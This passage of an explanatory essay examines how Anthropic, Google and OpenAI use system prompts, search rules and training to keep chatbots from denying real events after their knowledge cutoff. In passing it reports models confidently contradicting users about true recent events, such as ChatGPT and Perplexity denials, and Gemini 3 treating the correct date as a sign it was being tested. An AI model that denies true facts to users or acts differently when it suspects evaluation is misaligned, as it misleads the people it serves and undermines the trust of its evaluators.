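Anthropic has sometimes given Claude a cutoff date earlier than the end of its training data. Claude 4's training data ran to March 2025, according to Anthropic's documentation, but its system prompt gave the end of January. Willison guesses that the earlier date keeps the model from answering confidently about months it only partly knows. However, it may also lead Claude to withhold what it does know about February and March. Fable 5.1 has no such gap, because both its cutoffs are June 2026.

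Under one of the published prompts for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude should answer questions about events very close to its cutoff, such as Donald Trump's election in November 2024, but say that its information may be limited. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no equivalent. Developers can also easily get the cutoff date itself wrong. The Haiku page, for example, gives the model a cutoff of July 2024 in text conversations and December 2024 in conversations with images, although the weights are presumably the same in both.

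Other instructions can conflict with the rule. According to Willison, the Claude 4 prompt warns that a user's message may contain a false statement, which Claude should check if it is uncertain. The prompt also tells Claude to think carefully before accepting a correction, since users make mistakes too. Both instructions are reasonable, but with search off, Claude can check a statement only against its memory. If it has called Paul Horn the minister and the user replies that Lind replaced him, one instruction tells Claude to be careful about accepting the correction and another tells it not to deny the news. The passages Willison quotes do not specify which instruction takes priority.

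In one such conflict, the Fable 5.1 prompt does tell Claude to trust its memory over the user. Claude may reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but it should go by what it knows of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so". That makes sense, because a publication date never changes and the user has something to gain from being believed. But ministers do change, and a user who mentions a new one normally has nothing to gain from being believed.

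The rule also covers only some Claude users. Anthropic notes that its prompt updates do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, so a company that wants the rule has to write it into its own prompt. Some older models lack the rule even in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026) shows that a revision to that model's prompt on 29 May 2026 added a sentence about people switching between models but kept the July 2024 approach, with a cutoff of August 2023, by then 33 months past, and no rule about later claims.

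Anthropic publishes its prompts without test results, so there is little public evidence on whether the rule works. In the most useful case, Brave reproduced the denial of Charlie Kirk's death in the official Claude chat at some point after September 2025. Anthropic's prompts contained the rule in May 2025 and again in February 2026, so the chat that Brave used very probably had it too. But this is only one failure, and the rule may have prevented many others.

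Outsiders could cheaply measure the effect of the paragraph on the cutoff in Anthropic's prompt, because the API leaves out that prompt and its wording is public. A researcher could give the same model the same true and false claims about recent events twice, once with only the date in the prompt and once with the paragraph added, and compare how often the model denies them.

### A single fact supplied by hand

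Sometimes Anthropic puts the missing fact itself in the prompt. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for approved organisations, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it suspended access to both to comply with American export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May, so its training data covers none of this.

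Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a notice that gives these dates and states that the model knows of the events only from the notice. Under the notice, Claude should confirm the events if asked, not deny the suspension, and look for newer information if it can search. Willison (2026), who quoted the notice in August, says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The notice was still in the prompt on 9 November, alongside the general rule about later claims.

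The notice lets Claude confirm the facts of a suspension that Anthropic itself announced. Under the general rule alone, Claude would have to tell a customer that it could neither confirm nor deny the suspension.

Anthropic used the same method for Trump's 2024 election victory, which the Claude 4 prompt states along with his inauguration date. Both events came before that model's stated cutoff, so it had probably already learned about them in training. According to Willison, Anthropic included the election result because models had learned very well to reject Trump's false claim that he won in 2020. Stating a fact in the prompt can therefore also help a model use newer information from its training instead of older information.

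Supplying facts by hand doesn't scale, mainly because even a thousand notices would cover very little of what happens in a year. Length is a smaller problem. The Opus 5 notice takes about 140 words, so a thousand like it would come to 140,000 words, or very roughly 190,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, a context of a million tokens and a price of $8 per million input tokens. The notices would fit, but reading them would add about $1.50 to each message. Developers can reduce that cost by storing the processed text and reusing it.

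Choosing which facts to include is the harder problem. Anthropic could foresee questions about the suspension of its own models, but it can't predict which new ministers, software versions and recalled medicines people will mention. Those facts lead to most everyday disputes. A long list would also distract the model. Willison notes that models tend to bring up whatever is in their system prompt, which is why Anthropic told Claude 4 not to mention the election result unless it was relevant.

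Notices also go out of date. The November prompt for Opus 5 still describes the redirection of some Fable users' questions to Opus 5 as "very recent", although Opus 5 had been out for at least three months. The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September lists Opus 5 among the newest Claude models, but by 30 October the Opus 5 prompt listed Opus 5.5. A model using the September list would have reason to tell a user that Opus 5.5 doesn't exist, although Anthropic does warn the model that product details may have changed.

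### Instructions from Google and OpenAI

Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 focus on dates, telling the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries and to remember the current year and its knowledge cutoff. The first instruction is meant to stop the model from adding "2024" to a search in 2026. A developer who copies a sentence naming the year must update it every January, or the model will be given an outdated year.

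Google also warns developers that Gemini may rely on its training data even when the context contradicts that data. Including the date in the prompt would not fully solve this, since users found that Gemini 3 treated the correct date as a sign that someone was testing it.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Its first edition, from May 2024, ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about the capture of Nicolás Maduro was a confident wrong answer, and "I don't know" would have ranked two places higher. But a model can follow this ranking only if it can detect that it might be wrong. ChatGPT's reply had no hedge, so an instruction to hedge when uncertain might not have changed it.

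### What a date or a stated cutoff changes

Putting today's date in the prompt is the easiest remedy. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the date now appears only once in Fable 5.1's prompt, a few lines from the end. Placing it that late probably saves money, because the service can reuse its processing of everything before the first word that changes.

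Giving a model the current date reliably corrects the year it states. It does much less to correct the model's underlying sense of the present, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with verb tenses. The date can also help the model use a newer fact that is already in its weights, as Hossain and colleagues showed, but it can't supply a missing one.

A stated cutoff has a stronger and less predictable effect. In the GPT-4o test described earlier, the model denied that Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping, but answered correctly when the cutoff in the prompt was moved by a month. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) studied the opposite change by telling models to behave as if their knowledge ended earlier than it did. This worked fairly well for questions directly about a later fact, but much less well when the later fact was only a cause of something in the question. In a hypothetical example,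 a model told that its knowledge ends in 2019 might decline to discuss the pandemic but still predict unusually few air passengers for 2020.

A stated cutoff therefore mainly changes what a model is willing to say, and the model still uses the knowledge behind the answer. The same may be true of a rule that tries to prevent wrong corrections by telling the model not to deny later claims. Claude could follow the rule when a user asks directly whether Lind is minister, but still address the letter to Horn because his name remains more probable. None of these tests measured how often that happens.

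### Rules that require a search

Unlike a rule about wording, a search can supply the missing fact, so the instructions on when to search matter a great deal. Anthropic does not include them in its published prompts, but Willison's article on Claude 4 quotes a leaked version from May 2025. In that version, Claude should search immediately for time-sensitive topics. If it is unclear whether a search is needed, Claude should answer directly and offer to search.

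That order is unhelpful when a user mentions something unfamiliar, because the assistant answers from memory, possibly denying what the user said, and only then offers the search that would have prevented the denial. Under the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, Claude should instead call a tool that could supply missing information before asking the person for it, and search again if the first results are off target.

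The current search instructions are not public. According to a response Willison got from Fable 5.1, the model's full context includes separate blocks on web search and other tools, each added when that tool is switched on. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, but the leaked Claude 4 prompt had the same structure.

Anthropic publishes one compulsory search rule, which covers over-the-counter medicines for children. If web search is available, Claude Opus 5 must find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If search is unavailable or finds no label, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the person to the printed label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A similar rule for recent events could require Claude to search before contradicting a user about anything that changes, and to suspend judgement if the search finds nothing newer than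 the claim.

Such a rule would require far fewer searches than checking before every factual answer, because most messages don't lead to a dispute. It would still depend on the quality of the results, since Ahmed and colleagues showed that a single outdated page can overturn a correct answer. It also wouldn't have stopped Perplexity from denying Chuck Norris's death, because Perplexity already had the news reports when it did so.

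### Changing the training

If post-training teaches models to treat unfamiliar things as false, as conjectured earlier, instructions can only hold that habit back. A developer could try to remove it with the training already suggested as a test of the conjecture, which adds true statements about events that happened after the main training text ends. The false statements in that training should be equally plausible, and most statements of both kinds should be passing remarks in requests for other work.

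The choice of what to reward matters most. The developer should reward the model for doing the task and for searching or suspending judgement, whether the statement is true or false. If the developer instead rewarded it for accepting true statements and rejecting false ones, the model could score well by memorising what happened in the months those statements cover. That would not help with later events, which the model might go back to denying.

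There is only indirect evidence that this would work. Changing the years in post-training examples changed the year that OLMo 2 stated, so this kind of training can change what a model treats as the present. But Li and colleagues' mixed training made models worse at accepting true statements as well as better at resisting false ones, so the proportion of true and false statements in the examples would need to resemble that in what users report.

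The results on prompted cutoffs suggest that telling a model that its cutoff is earlier than it really is, and treating things it already knows as news, would be a poor substitute for waiting for new events. The model would still have the facts in its weights, so it would not be practising on anything new to it.

### Training more often

Anthropic released three Fable models between 9 June and 9 November 2026. Someone who moved from Fable 5.1 to its successor on the day it came out would never have used a model whose stated cutoff was more than 132 days old. With the same assumed rates of change as before, that is a large improvement on a gap of 18 months:

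| Fact | Chance of a change in 18 months | Chance of a change in 132 days |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a ministerial office | 31% | 9% |
| Latest version of a program with yearly releases | 78% | 30% |
| Price of a subscription | 95% | 51% |

Even so, half of the prices would be out of date. The number of wrong corrections would probably also fall by less than you would expect from these figures, because people disproportionately mention recent facts, such as this week's news or the version they installed this morning, which are too new even for a model with a two-month gap. And a new release doesn't help people who stay on an old model, such as those still using Opus 3, whose knowledge ends in August 2023.
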